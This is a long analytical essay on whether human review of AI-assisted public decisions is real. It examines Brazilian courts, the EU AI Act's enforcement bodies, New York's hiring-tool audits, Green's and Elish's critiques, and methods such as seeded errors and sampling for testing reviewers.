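The survey provides little information about the quality of review. IT staff completed 78% of the forms, so most answers did not come from the judges who do the reviewing. The courts rated inadequate human supervision as only a moderate concern and errors in AI content as a very high one, although supervision is supposed to catch those errors. According to minutes of the judiciary's national AI committee, CNJ's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025), most courts were still adapting to the resolution or had not yet assessed whether they complied with it. Most projects also had no defined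 measures of performance or impact.

Premature load bearing describes this case better than mimicry does, since the resolution adds a duty of careful verification to one of the heaviest judicial caseloads in the world. Mimicry fits poorly because Brazil revised its own 2020 rules after a public hearing, and the council collected and published the evidence of its courts' shortcomings, which an institution interested only in appearances would avoid. But eight months is a short time to change 51 courts, and some of the gaps may have closed since.

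### When the existing office is worse

The cases so far compare automated systems with careful human decisions, which many people never receive. Pritchett and colleagues describe states with widespread corruption, where some public employees do not turn up for work. For a family whose local official demands a bribe, an automated system could be an improvement even if human review of it is only nominal. A formula gives the same result for identical records and leaves officials fewer opportunities to ask for money, although whoever enters or corrects the records may still demand bribes.

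Delay is another reason to accept imperfect supervision. Cases pending in Brazil's courts at the end of 2024 had been open for an average of four years. If AI drafts halved that time and slightly increased the number of wrong rulings, many litigants would probably be better off, particularly if they could appeal.

Pritchett and colleagues draw an analogy with computing. Early personal computers were inferior to mainframes, and engineers at leading firms dismissed them for it, but the cheaper machines came to meet most users' needs better. By the same reasoning, a welfare system that experts consider crude might serve people whom the existing offices never reach.

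Whether an automated system gets a benefit to more eligible families than local offices do depends partly on how often wrongful refusals are corrected. Suppose 10,000 families are entitled to the benefit. Local offices approve 6,500 of them, and a third of the rest succeed when they complain in person, bringing the total to about 7,670. An automated system approves 8,000, but only one in twenty of the rest can get the mistake corrected, bringing the total to 8,100. The system still reaches more families, but its lead falls from 1,500 to about 430. If it had approved only 7,500 at first, its total would have been 7,625, slightly fewer than the offices reached.

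To find out which situation a country is in, a government could introduce the system in randomly chosen districts first and compare them with districts still waiting for it. Researchers have run field experiments on audits in Brazil, Indonesia and India, so such a test is feasible in countries with limited administrative capacity. An independent team would visit a sample of households in both groups, including families that never applied, and work out what each was entitled to. It would compare wrongful refusals, wrongful payments, bribes, waiting times and how long it took people to get errors corrected. A third group of districts could use the system but require a home visit before any cancellation, to show whether the visits were worth their cost.

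Neither Serbia's falling totals nor the World Bank's comparison of Takaful with other Jordanian programmes answers this question, because neither shows how the same families would have done under the alternative. Until someone makes that comparison, the opposing case is more convincing for systems that add people to a programme than for those that remove them. A family that loses its ration card has to find food the same week, whereas one that the software fails to find is no worse off than before.

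## Can regulators and auditors tell whether the review is real?

An independent team could find wrongly refused families in Jordan or Telangana by visiting households, without the agency's help. But a regulator checking whether officers review files properly depends much more on the agency, which holds the records and employs the officers.

### What an outsider would have to see

A log of decisions can sometimes prove that officers did not review their files properly. Suppose an officer approved 500 recommendations in a 37.5-hour week, an average of at most 4.5 minutes each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the officer could have properly checked at most 112 of them. But a log showing only 100 approvals would not prove that the officer checked those files properly, because the officer could have approved them without opening them.

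An auditor can learn more from a record of which documents the officer opened. An officer who approved a stop without opening the wage records could not have noticed the early payroll. Review times are less reliable because a screen left open over lunch looks like a careful review. An agency that expects an audit can also tell its staff to wait before they click. Recording every click puts officers under surveillance, which their union may reasonably oppose.

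Written reasons are useful if they contain something the system did not supply. An officer who writes "employer paid January wages on 23 December" has probably read the file. The words "I agree with the recommendation" in 300 files suggest somebody pasted them.

Pressure from managers may not appear in these records. If managers forbid staff to reject recommendations, as some did in Polish job centres, the log shows only a low override rate. An auditor would need to interview officers without their managers present and protect them from retaliation.

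To measure the detection rate, the auditor needs cases with known correct answers. The auditor could get them by rechecking 500 of the invented agency's recommendations, chosen at random. This would take 167 hours at 20 minutes per case, and about 20 of the recommendations would be wrong. If officers had caught 14 of those 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 86%. If they had caught only one, it would very probably be below 25%. A sample this size can therefore expose nominal review but can't distinguish good review from mediocre review.

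An auditor can get a more precise answer with seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among real cases. If officers caught 70 of 100 seeded errors, the plausible range for the share they catch would narrow to about 60% to 78%. Finding 100 naturally occurring errors would mean rechecking around 2,500 cases. But an outside auditor needs help from someone at the agency to plant the errors, and the test fails if officers learn which cases to look for.

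The EU's AI Act does not guarantee that most of this evidence will exist. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. But remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act specifies that the log must identify the people who checked a result. A benefits agency could arguably keep a lawful log of everything its model did without recording what the reviewing officer opened.

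### Who supervises the deployers

National market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act's rules on most deployers. They can investigate, order corrections and impose penalties. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* says they can also access providers' documentation, data sets and source code. Those materials would help an inspector understand why the benefits model flagged a claim, but they wouldn't show whether the officer read the claim.

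The authorities can also use the EU's general market surveillance law, which provides for on-site inspections. That law is meant to keep non-compliant products off the market, and the governments have mostly chosen bodies with experience in that kind of work. Italy named its cybersecurity agency, Lithuania its communications regulator, and Finland a group that includes its energy and medicines authorities, according to a tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. These bodies may be good at testing software but have little experience judging casework in a welfare office.

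Data protection authorities may be better placed to tell whether human review is real. In the speech *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, European Data Protection Supervisor Wiewiórowski (2026) stresses that these authorities keep all their existing powers over AI that processes personal data, even where a government has given them no role under the AI Act. Under the GDPR, they already have to judge whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision. The Dutch authority used its data protection powers to examine the tax authority's systems in the childcare benefit scandal.

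Each member state also had to name bodies that protect fundamental rights. The Future of Life Institute reports that all 27 had done so by June 2026. These bodies can request documents that the AI Act requires someone to create or keep, if they need them for their work. That power does not help much if nobody had to record how the officer reviewed the claim.

### How ready are the authorities?

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities and a single point of contact. By March 2026, the Commission had listed contact points for eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliament briefing *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026).

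That count is a weak measure of readiness. Germany's contact point mainly collects and passes on information, such as other authorities' email addresses, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*. The Commission's list can also lag behind national law. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) found authorities in national legal texts that did not yet appear on the Commission's sites.

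The Future of Life Institute found that, as of 17 June 2026, nine states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify AI systems. Another 12 had proposed authorities or appointed only one, and six had appointed none.

Germany has since moved out of the middle group. Its law took effect on 29 July and put the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, in charge of market surveillance and complaints, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark among the nine because of a law that took effect in August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that the government was still choosing authorities, because a bill on supervision had lapsed when an election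 was called. The 2025 law may have covered only part of the Act. At least nine states, or ten counting Denmark, had therefore named both authorities by August 2026.

These delays were among the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The second recital of the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation describes the result as a heavier compliance burden than expected. Companies do bear that burden, but the recital does not mention the claimant, who has no authority to complain to if a government has not named one.

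A named authority may still lack staff. The AI Act requires national authorities to have adequate technical, financial and human resources, but governments decide their budgets. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur took over supervision of online platforms in 2024, and of the AI Act and the EU's Data Act in 2026. According to *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026), the German government planned no more posts in the agency's services and platforms area, although the gap between staff and calculated need there had become huge. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) lists capacity constraints among the reasons why member states were struggling to enforce the Act consistently.

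The workload formula applies to inspectors too. An inspector with 1,500 hours a year could recheck 500 cases at each of about nine agencies, leaving no time for interviews, reports or complaints. An authority with five such inspectors would need more than four years to visit 200 agencies once.

Supervisors who are short of staff tend to ask institutions to report on themselves. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, enforces the AI Act within the EU's own institutions. His office set up a separate AI unit with new recruits and officers from other teams. Before the Act's bans took effect in February 2025, the office asked the institutions to look for prohibited uses of AI, stop any they found and report back. Wiewiórowski said none reported any. An institution can probably report prohibited uses accurately if it has a good list of its systems. Reporting that its reviewers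 miss most errors would be much harder, because it would have to measure their work first.

### The 36 people in Brussels

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the Commission's AI Office had a unit of 36 people to evaluate AI models. Since 2 August, the Office has been able to demand documents from companies that make the most advanced models, evaluate those models, and fine companies that do not comply. Its safety unit had about 40 people by late September, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

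*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts called for 160 staff by 2030. The article also suggests that enforcement will become more systematic as the unit grows, and advises Czech firms that use AI in health care or recruitment to prepare.

But the unit does not supervise ordinary deployers. A Czech employer answers to Czech authorities, and a German benefits agency answers to German ones. More staff in Brussels might give deployers better information about the models in their systems, but even 160 model evaluators would not check whether a benefits officer had opened the wage records.

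### Thirty-two companies in New York

New York City offers a rare measurement of how much a regulator misses. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias and the employer has given the required notices. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief public auditor, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The city had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

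The auditors described the 17 violations as potential. If all were real, the city had found about 6% of them. If only half were real, it had found about 12%. One company can account for several violations, so the 17 instances do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

Both reviews used bias audits that the companies had posted publicly, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT firm's guide. The auditors therefore probably found more by reading them more carefully or knowing better what to look for, rather than through special access. Both teams may have missed other violations. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or did not post an audit.

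RiskTemplate reports that the city received two complaints and that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place. Most applicants have little reason to complain about a tool if they don't know that an employer used it. The EU could face the same problem, because the Commission expects complaints to be essential to enforcement. Even a claimant who knows that the agency stopped a payment cannot see how long the officer spent on the file.

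The Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city accepted most of the recommendations, which included interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools. An inspector would need the same methods to judge human review, because they show how people use a tool and not just what its owner has published about it.

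Local Law 144 does not require anyone to test human review, so the bias audit is only indirect evidence of whether the review is real. But human review can affect whether the law applies, because the law covers tools that "substantially" assist or replace a human decision. An employer can argue that it needs no bias audit because its recruiters treat the score as a minor factor. To find out whether the recruiters in fact accept every ranking, a regulator would have to watch them work or examine their decisions.

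The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. A state audit criticised this in 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city responded that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are reporting more fully, using more AI, or both.

### Can private auditors fill the gap?

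Using private auditors could increase the number of inspectors without a larger public budget, but whether those auditors can see enough depends on their client. An agency that wants to know how well its officers review can give an auditor full case files, arrange confidential interviews and help plant test errors. It might give a private firm better access than a regulator could get through formal demands. But an agency that mainly wants a certificate can limit the audit to its written procedures, and a private firm usually has no legal power to demand more.

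An auditor chosen and paid by the agency it audits may lose the next contract if it reports bad results. New York City requires auditors to be independent, but its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection makes employers responsible for ensuring that an audit takes place. A regulator could instead assign the auditor and pay it from a common fund. This approach made auditors' reports more accurate in a field experiment with Indian factories.

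Even honest auditors test only what they were hired to test. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that New York's audits measure disparate impact, a difference in how often a tool favours people from different groups, and only for race and gender. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, any competent auditor with the data will calculate a ratio of 0.75. But an employer could publish an excellent ratio even if its recruiters approved every recommendation without reading it.

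The EU requires outside certification for even fewer systems: some biometric systems and AI in products that already need third-party assessment, such as certain medical devices. The certifying bodies must be independent of the provider and the operator. But they assess the system before it goes on the market, so they cannot know whether an agency will later give its reviewers two minutes per claim.

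Auditors also have no agreed method for judging human review. In 2023 the EU asked its standards organisations to write technical standards for high-risk systems, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, which covers how providers manage quality, appeared in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The others were still in development. Even a finished standard on human oversight might cover the design of the system without setting how many errors an agency's reviewers have to catch.

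Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the invented agency. One might pass it after confirming that an officer had approved each of the 120,000 recommendations and that all five officers had completed their training. The other might plant errors, find that officers caught 13% of them, and fail the agency. Without an agreed audit method, the agency could hire the first auditor.

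Public audit offices avoid some of these problems. They usually have a legal right to see an agency's records, and the agency does not choose them. The New York figures come from such an office, which repeated the regulator's work on the same companies. But its findings came 29 months after enforcement began, and an audit office that covers a whole government may not return to the same agency for years.

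## Does a requirement that cannot be met leave people worse off?

An agency whose officers approve nearly every AI recommendation can still tell the public that a person reviewed all 120,000 of them. Whether claimants would be better off without the review requirement depends on what the agency would have done instead. It might have used the AI system with no review, or had its officers keep deciding claims themselves. For optional work such as fraud checks, it might never have opened the cases.

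Suppose the invented agency's hurried reviewers catch 13% of the system's errors and overturn 1% of its correct recommendations.

| What the agency does | Wrong outcomes a year |
|---|---|
| Uses the AI system and briefly reviews everything | about 5,330 |
| Uses the AI system without review | 4,800 |
| Keeps its officers deciding claims, with 2% of decisions wrong | 2,400 |
| Keeps its officers deciding claims, with 6% of decisions wrong | 7,200 |

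The rule does the most harm here if it leads the agency to replace officers who were wrong only 2% of the time. It does good if the officers were wrong 6% of the time and the agency would not have bought the system without the rule.

### Green's argument

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about criminal risk scores and Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. They take three approaches:

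- Twenty restrict solely automated decisions or attach safeguards to them. Twelve of these let people ask for human intervention afterwards.
- Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, for example that judges need not follow a risk score.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human input. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider the other evidence.

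Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. A restriction on solely automated decisions changes nothing in courts and child-welfare offices where a person already makes the final decision. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a reviewer who does very little. A right to review afterwards depends on people the decision has already harmed to request it.

Officials also tend to use their discretion badly. Green cites studies in which American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations and training are meant to make review meaningful, but explanations can increase people's trust in wrong answers, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

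This is a fair description of an officer who has less than four minutes and no information beyond what the system shows, but it is too sweeping for all reviewers. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline workers overrode many wrong scores, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far more often than their juniors.

Green also claims that ineffective review does harm, because it lets institutions answer objections to a system without fixing the system. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings with each score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

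Green finds this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so courts have no reason to use a score that never changes any. A court that distrusted the score should have kept it from judges until it improved.

*Loomis* shows a court using human discretion to justify a tool it had doubts about, but not that the court would have banned the tool without that justification. Green does not compare places that have these requirements with places that don't. The argument is most convincing where a promise of human review could keep opponents from stopping a system, as they did in several American cities that banned police use of face recognition. It is less convincing for Michigan, whose unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud without promising that anyone would check.

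Newer American state laws that require human review have raised the same worry. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment". In Spatola's research, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. If so, an institution that promises careful review could provide it when a system starts but no longer be doing so a year later.

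### What Green would require instead

Green would require an agency to justify a system in writing before using it. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police face recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far rigorous, public tests support the system. Green does not want governments to let systems run without human review or to reject algorithms altogether.

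| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy system** | Mainly people, with AI only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| **More trustworthy system** | Mainly or only AI | Mainly people, with AI only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency plans to combine people and AI, it would have to show by experiment that people can oversee the system and that decisions improve. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because that is quick and cheap, and then the officials who would use the system. The agency would also need a plan to monitor their work afterwards.

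The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. Another is the procedure by which US federal agencies publish a proposed regulation and respond to public comments.

An agency that cannot staff its reviews might also struggle to run experiments, but an experiment takes far less time. If 40 officers each spent a 7.5-hour day on test cases, the experiment would use 300 hours, while proper review of all 120,000 recommendations would take 40,000 hours every year. A small town with three caseworkers could not run such an experiment alone, and results from elsewhere might not apply because, as Green notes, officials' responses depend on local details.

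Democratic approval is a less certain safeguard, because people on benefits are a minority and voters may like a harsh system. Australian ministers supported Robodebt. Still, Green's process would have made the government defend income averaging in public before it claimed money from anyone.

### The moral crumple zone

Green also argues that these requirements move responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

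Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open and water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. The operators' instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. Managers had also let a recurring pipe blockage continue for weeks. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators did make mistakes, but they were relying on instruments that other people had designed.

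In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in safety features, which might have braked in time. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. Some of the blame was probably fair, since the driver may have been watching a phone. But people are bad at staying alert for rare emergencies, as her job required.

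Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false face match. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Elish's paper is about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability, and it does not claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

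Failures in welfare systems also tend to emerge slowly, and blame for the largest ones has reached senior levels of government. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefit scandal, and Australia's royal commission examined ministers and senior officials. So there is less evidence that benefits officers become scapegoats than that drivers and detectives do. But fear of blame can cause harm even without actual blame, as it did in Poland's job centres.

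Without a reviewer, the managers who bought the system might be held responsible, but they could also blame the computer. Under the old process, an officer who wrongly stopped a payment would at least have had the time and information to decide correctly.

### When a reviewer costs the claimant legal rights

A token review should not take away claimants' rights to demand human intervention and contest a solely automated decision. But in practice, an agency that considers its own reviews meaningful will not offer those rights.

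Suppose 30,000 of the invented agency's recommendations are to stop a payment, and 3,000 of those are wrong. Brief review catches 13% of these errors, or 390. If the agency admitted that the decisions were automated, it could offer a 20-minute check to anyone who asked. At a 70% detection rate, these checks would correct just as many errors if about 560 of the 3,000 people wrongly affected (19%) requested one. The agency's five reviewers could handle even 6,000 requests, which would take 2,000 of their 7,500 hours.

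If more than 19% asked, the agency would correct more errors without the initial reviewer. But they would go without money while they waited, and anyone too ill or confused to ask would get nothing.

Many benefit schemes let claimants appeal a decision whether it was made by a person or a computer, so losing these rights is less serious for them. The loss matters more to people like the Polish job seekers, who had no right to appeal against their profile.

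### The Minab strike and the final human decision

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the US military's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the school site as a target.

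David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said in June that a human makes the final decision. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

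The Pentagon opened its own investigation in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

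Outsiders know about the findings only through officials who spoke to journalists. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the internal review cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and the headline overstates AI's role, since the officials cited it as one cause among several.

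Even if Petraeus is right, we cannot tell from his statement what the person who decided could see or how long they had. If the images were too old to show a school, a careful reviewer might have approved the target, and so might analysts working without Maven. A slower process could have given someone time to look for newer images. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, although many people can check targets at the same time.

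### What else a reviewer can do

Green judges human review mainly by whether it prevents harm from bad decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list eight other reasons why a law might require a person. The person might:

- take over if the system breaks down;
- give reasons for the decision;
- protect the dignity of the people it affects;
- take responsibility for it;
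- stand as proof that someone has done something about the risks;
- slow the system down;
- keep a job that the system would otherwise replace;
- help people deal with the system.

A reviewer who catches few errors could still be useful in some of these roles. If an officer explains that two wage payments in December triggered the decision, the claimant knows to send in a letter about the early payroll. Crootof and colleagues point out that this officer needs to understand the system's reasoning but, unlike an officer who is supposed to correct errors, does not need the power to change the result. They want lawmakers to state which role the reviewer is meant to fill, so that others can tell whether the reviewer is succeeding.

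But explaining decisions and treating claimants with dignity also take time. An officer who knows only that the system reported "high risk, 87%" can't explain the decision, and Crootof and colleagues describe an explanation given without understanding the decision as little more than a rationalisation after the fact. If the officer approves the system's output without reading the file, the claimant is treated with no more respect than if the software had decided alone. The claimant has also lost the chance to talk to the person deciding, which the old process allowed.

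Crootof and colleagues also cite research in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. That gives agencies a reason to include a person, but it also supports Green's argument. If a reviewer's name makes a wrong decision look legitimate, a claimant may accept it instead of appealing.

A review requirement can limit harm by slowing the system down, even if the reviewer never spots an error. Michigan's software made 40,195 fraud findings by itself. Two officers who each spent 1,500 hours a year on review, at 20 minutes per finding, could have approved at most 9,000 a year. This protection disappears if the officers can approve a hundred cases with one click.

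### Is a weak check better than none?

Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan as a warning against leaving people out of decisions. Fraud findings there were wrong about half as often when a person was involved, although the reviewers may not account for all of the difference.

In the invented agency, hurried review helps when the recommendation is to stop a payment and does harm when it is to continue one. Among the 30,000 recommendations to stop a payment, reviewers save 390 people from a wrong stop and let 270 payments continue that should have ended. The gain is modest if every error counts equally, but losing the rent money is worse than receiving an overpayment. Among the 90,000 recommendations to continue a payment, reviewers correct 234 errors but cut off 882 people who were entitled to their money.

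Reviewing everything would therefore increase the number of people wrongly cut off from 3,000 to 3,492, while reviewing only the stops would reduce it to 2,610. A weak check of stops is better than AI with no review, but it would not be a good substitute for the investigations that Australian officers carried out before Robodebt.

### Using the duty to demand staff

A legal duty might also help an agency get the reviewers it lacks. A manager who asks the finance ministry for 22 more officers has a better case if the agency would break the law without them. Crootof and colleagues come close to this argument when they say identifying the reviewer's role encourages organisations to provide the authority and abilities the role requires.

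Courts can sometimes order a review, as India's Supreme Court did over Telangana's cancelled ration cards. The threat of having to switch a system off, as in the US rules for high-impact AI, could also strengthen the manager's case.

A vague duty gives the manager a much weaker case for more reviewers. The finance ministry can reply that five are enough, and none of the main legal texts gives a number that would prove it wrong. The poor record of the earlier US requirements on AI also suggests that a duty alone may not get the work done.

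But lawmakers can strengthen a weak duty. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act because it did not require deployers to train their reviewers or give them authority within the organisation. The final Act requires both. If the EU had dropped the human review requirement because the draft was inadequate, deployers might have neither duty.

### Should a person check every decision in advance?

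In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer (2026), who runs cyber defence for a small island state, argues that the usual human review requirement puts the check in the wrong place. Palmer compares it to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. Palmer accepts that oversight needs authority, competence and independence from the AI's output, but thinks the oversight system as a whole should have these qualities. The organisation would test an AI system before using it, monitor it, halt it automatically if it misbehaved, and give people a quick way to contest and correct decisions.

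An analyst with the authority to suspend the model would prevent more wrong stops from the early-payroll error than an officer who caught one. But someone has to use that authority, and New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development was slow to act on the gap in energy payments even after finding it.

Palmer also suggests that a second, different AI model could review the first at least as well as a person could, but offers no evidence. Two models that read the same incorrect wage record could easily make the same mistake.

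The Global Privacy Assembly, an international network of data protection authorities, disagrees. In a 2025 resolution that Palmer quotes, it considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if people can get help only after a decision has affected them. Their disagreement is limited, because Palmer would keep a human who can hear the person and change the outcome for decisions that seriously affect someone. Stopping a benefit clearly qualifies, while continuing a payment usually doesn't. If the invented agency checked only the 30,000 recommendations to stop a payment, its five reviewers would have 15 minutes for each instead of 3.75, but a proper check takes 20.

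## How can an institution test whether it is able to supervise a system?

Before the invented agency relies on 15-minute checks of the system's recommendations to stop payments, it can test whether those checks catch enough errors. It would forecast the number of recommendations, measure how long a proper review takes on real files, and add deliberate errors to live cases. It would also check that officers can get the evidence they need and reverse an output. Before the test starts, it would write down what result would keep the system out of use.

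### Count the work first

An institution can forecast its caseload and time how long a proper check takes without using statistics, and these two figures alone can show that a plan is unworkable. Suppose an agency's system recommends stopping 30,000 payments a year, and each recommendation takes 20 minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take 10,000 hours, but the reviewers have 7,500. The agency needs seven reviewers, a system that recommends no more than 22,500 stops a year, or evidence that 15 minutes per check is enough.

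The forecast should cover the busiest month as well as the year. If 3,600 of the recommendations arrived in December, the reviewers would have only about ten minutes for each, and December is also when the early-payroll errors occur.

Officers should time their reviews of ordinary files on their usual computers. The timing should run until the decision is final, so that it includes waiting for a slow wage database and writing up the reasons. A specialist should also decide the same files independently, because quick but wrong reviews would understate how long the job takes.

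Testing officers is a better way to find out whether they can supervise the system than asking them whether they feel able to. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code, some of which had defects with no visible symptoms. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident, partly because they had run generic checks that could not reveal them.

### Plant errors in live work

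A tester could seed an error by taking a closed claim that the agency paid correctly and attaching a recommendation to stop the payment. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgement in scientific work that uses AI, calls for establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified reference and introducing one known change. With only one change, the tester knows exactly what an officer missed.

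The seeded errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, in roughly the same proportions. Online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures caught 82% of simple digit errors and 31% of errors about the rules. At those rates, reviewers would score about 72% on a test with 40 simple errors and 10 rule errors, but the same reviewers would score about 41% on a test with 10 simple errors and 40 rule errors.

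Officers can know that the agency plants cases with errors, called seeds, as long as they do not know which cases are seeds. An officer who looks up a seeded claimant in another database should find matching records, or the seed will be obvious. Someone must also intercept any seed that officers miss, so that it never stops a real payment.

Seeding errors into live work tests whether officers will reject a wrong output as well as whether they can recognise one. A classroom exercise would be easier to run, but it would leave out the caseload, the interruptions and the manager who dislikes overrides. *Known Good, Known Bad* also compares neutral conditions with explicit instructions to audit. If officers caught 60% of seeded errors in ordinary work and 90% when told to look for errors, they would probably need more time or fewer distractions rather than another course on the benefit rules.

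Suppose the testers seed 50 errors and officers catch 30. The detection rate is 60%, but a sample of 50 leaves a wide margin. The Wilson interval, a standard range for an estimated proportion, is:

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is 0.6, *n* is 50, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which gives a range of about 46% to 72%. If 3,000 of the year's recommendations to stop a payment are wrong, the reviewers would miss between 840 and 1,620 of them.

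Fifty seeds are too few to rank individual officers fairly. With ten seeds each, an officer who caught six could have a true detection rate from 31% to 83%. That range is valid only if the seeds are as hard to spot as real errors and catching one does not affect the chance of catching another. If all 50 involved early payroll, an officer who worked out the first would probably catch the rest.

Testers must also recheck the outputs that officers reject, because an officer who rejects everything catches every seed.

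### Sample the outputs that nobody reviews

Under this plan, the agency would not routinely check its 90,000 recommendations to continue a payment. It can estimate their error rate by thoroughly checking a random sample of 300. If all 300 are correct, the true error rate is probably below about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which says that when a sample contains no errors, three divided by the sample size gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence. If 1% of these recommendations were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

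An error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 900 wrong decisions a year. The rule also assumes that the checker finds every error. If the checker finds only 70% of them, a clean sample shows only that the rate is probably below about 1.4%. A sample taken in March also can't rule out an error that appears only in December.

### Follow a rejection to the end

An officer may catch an error without preventing the harm. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft was filed anyway. The agency's testers should therefore check whether the payment continued after an officer rejected a stop, and how long the correction took.

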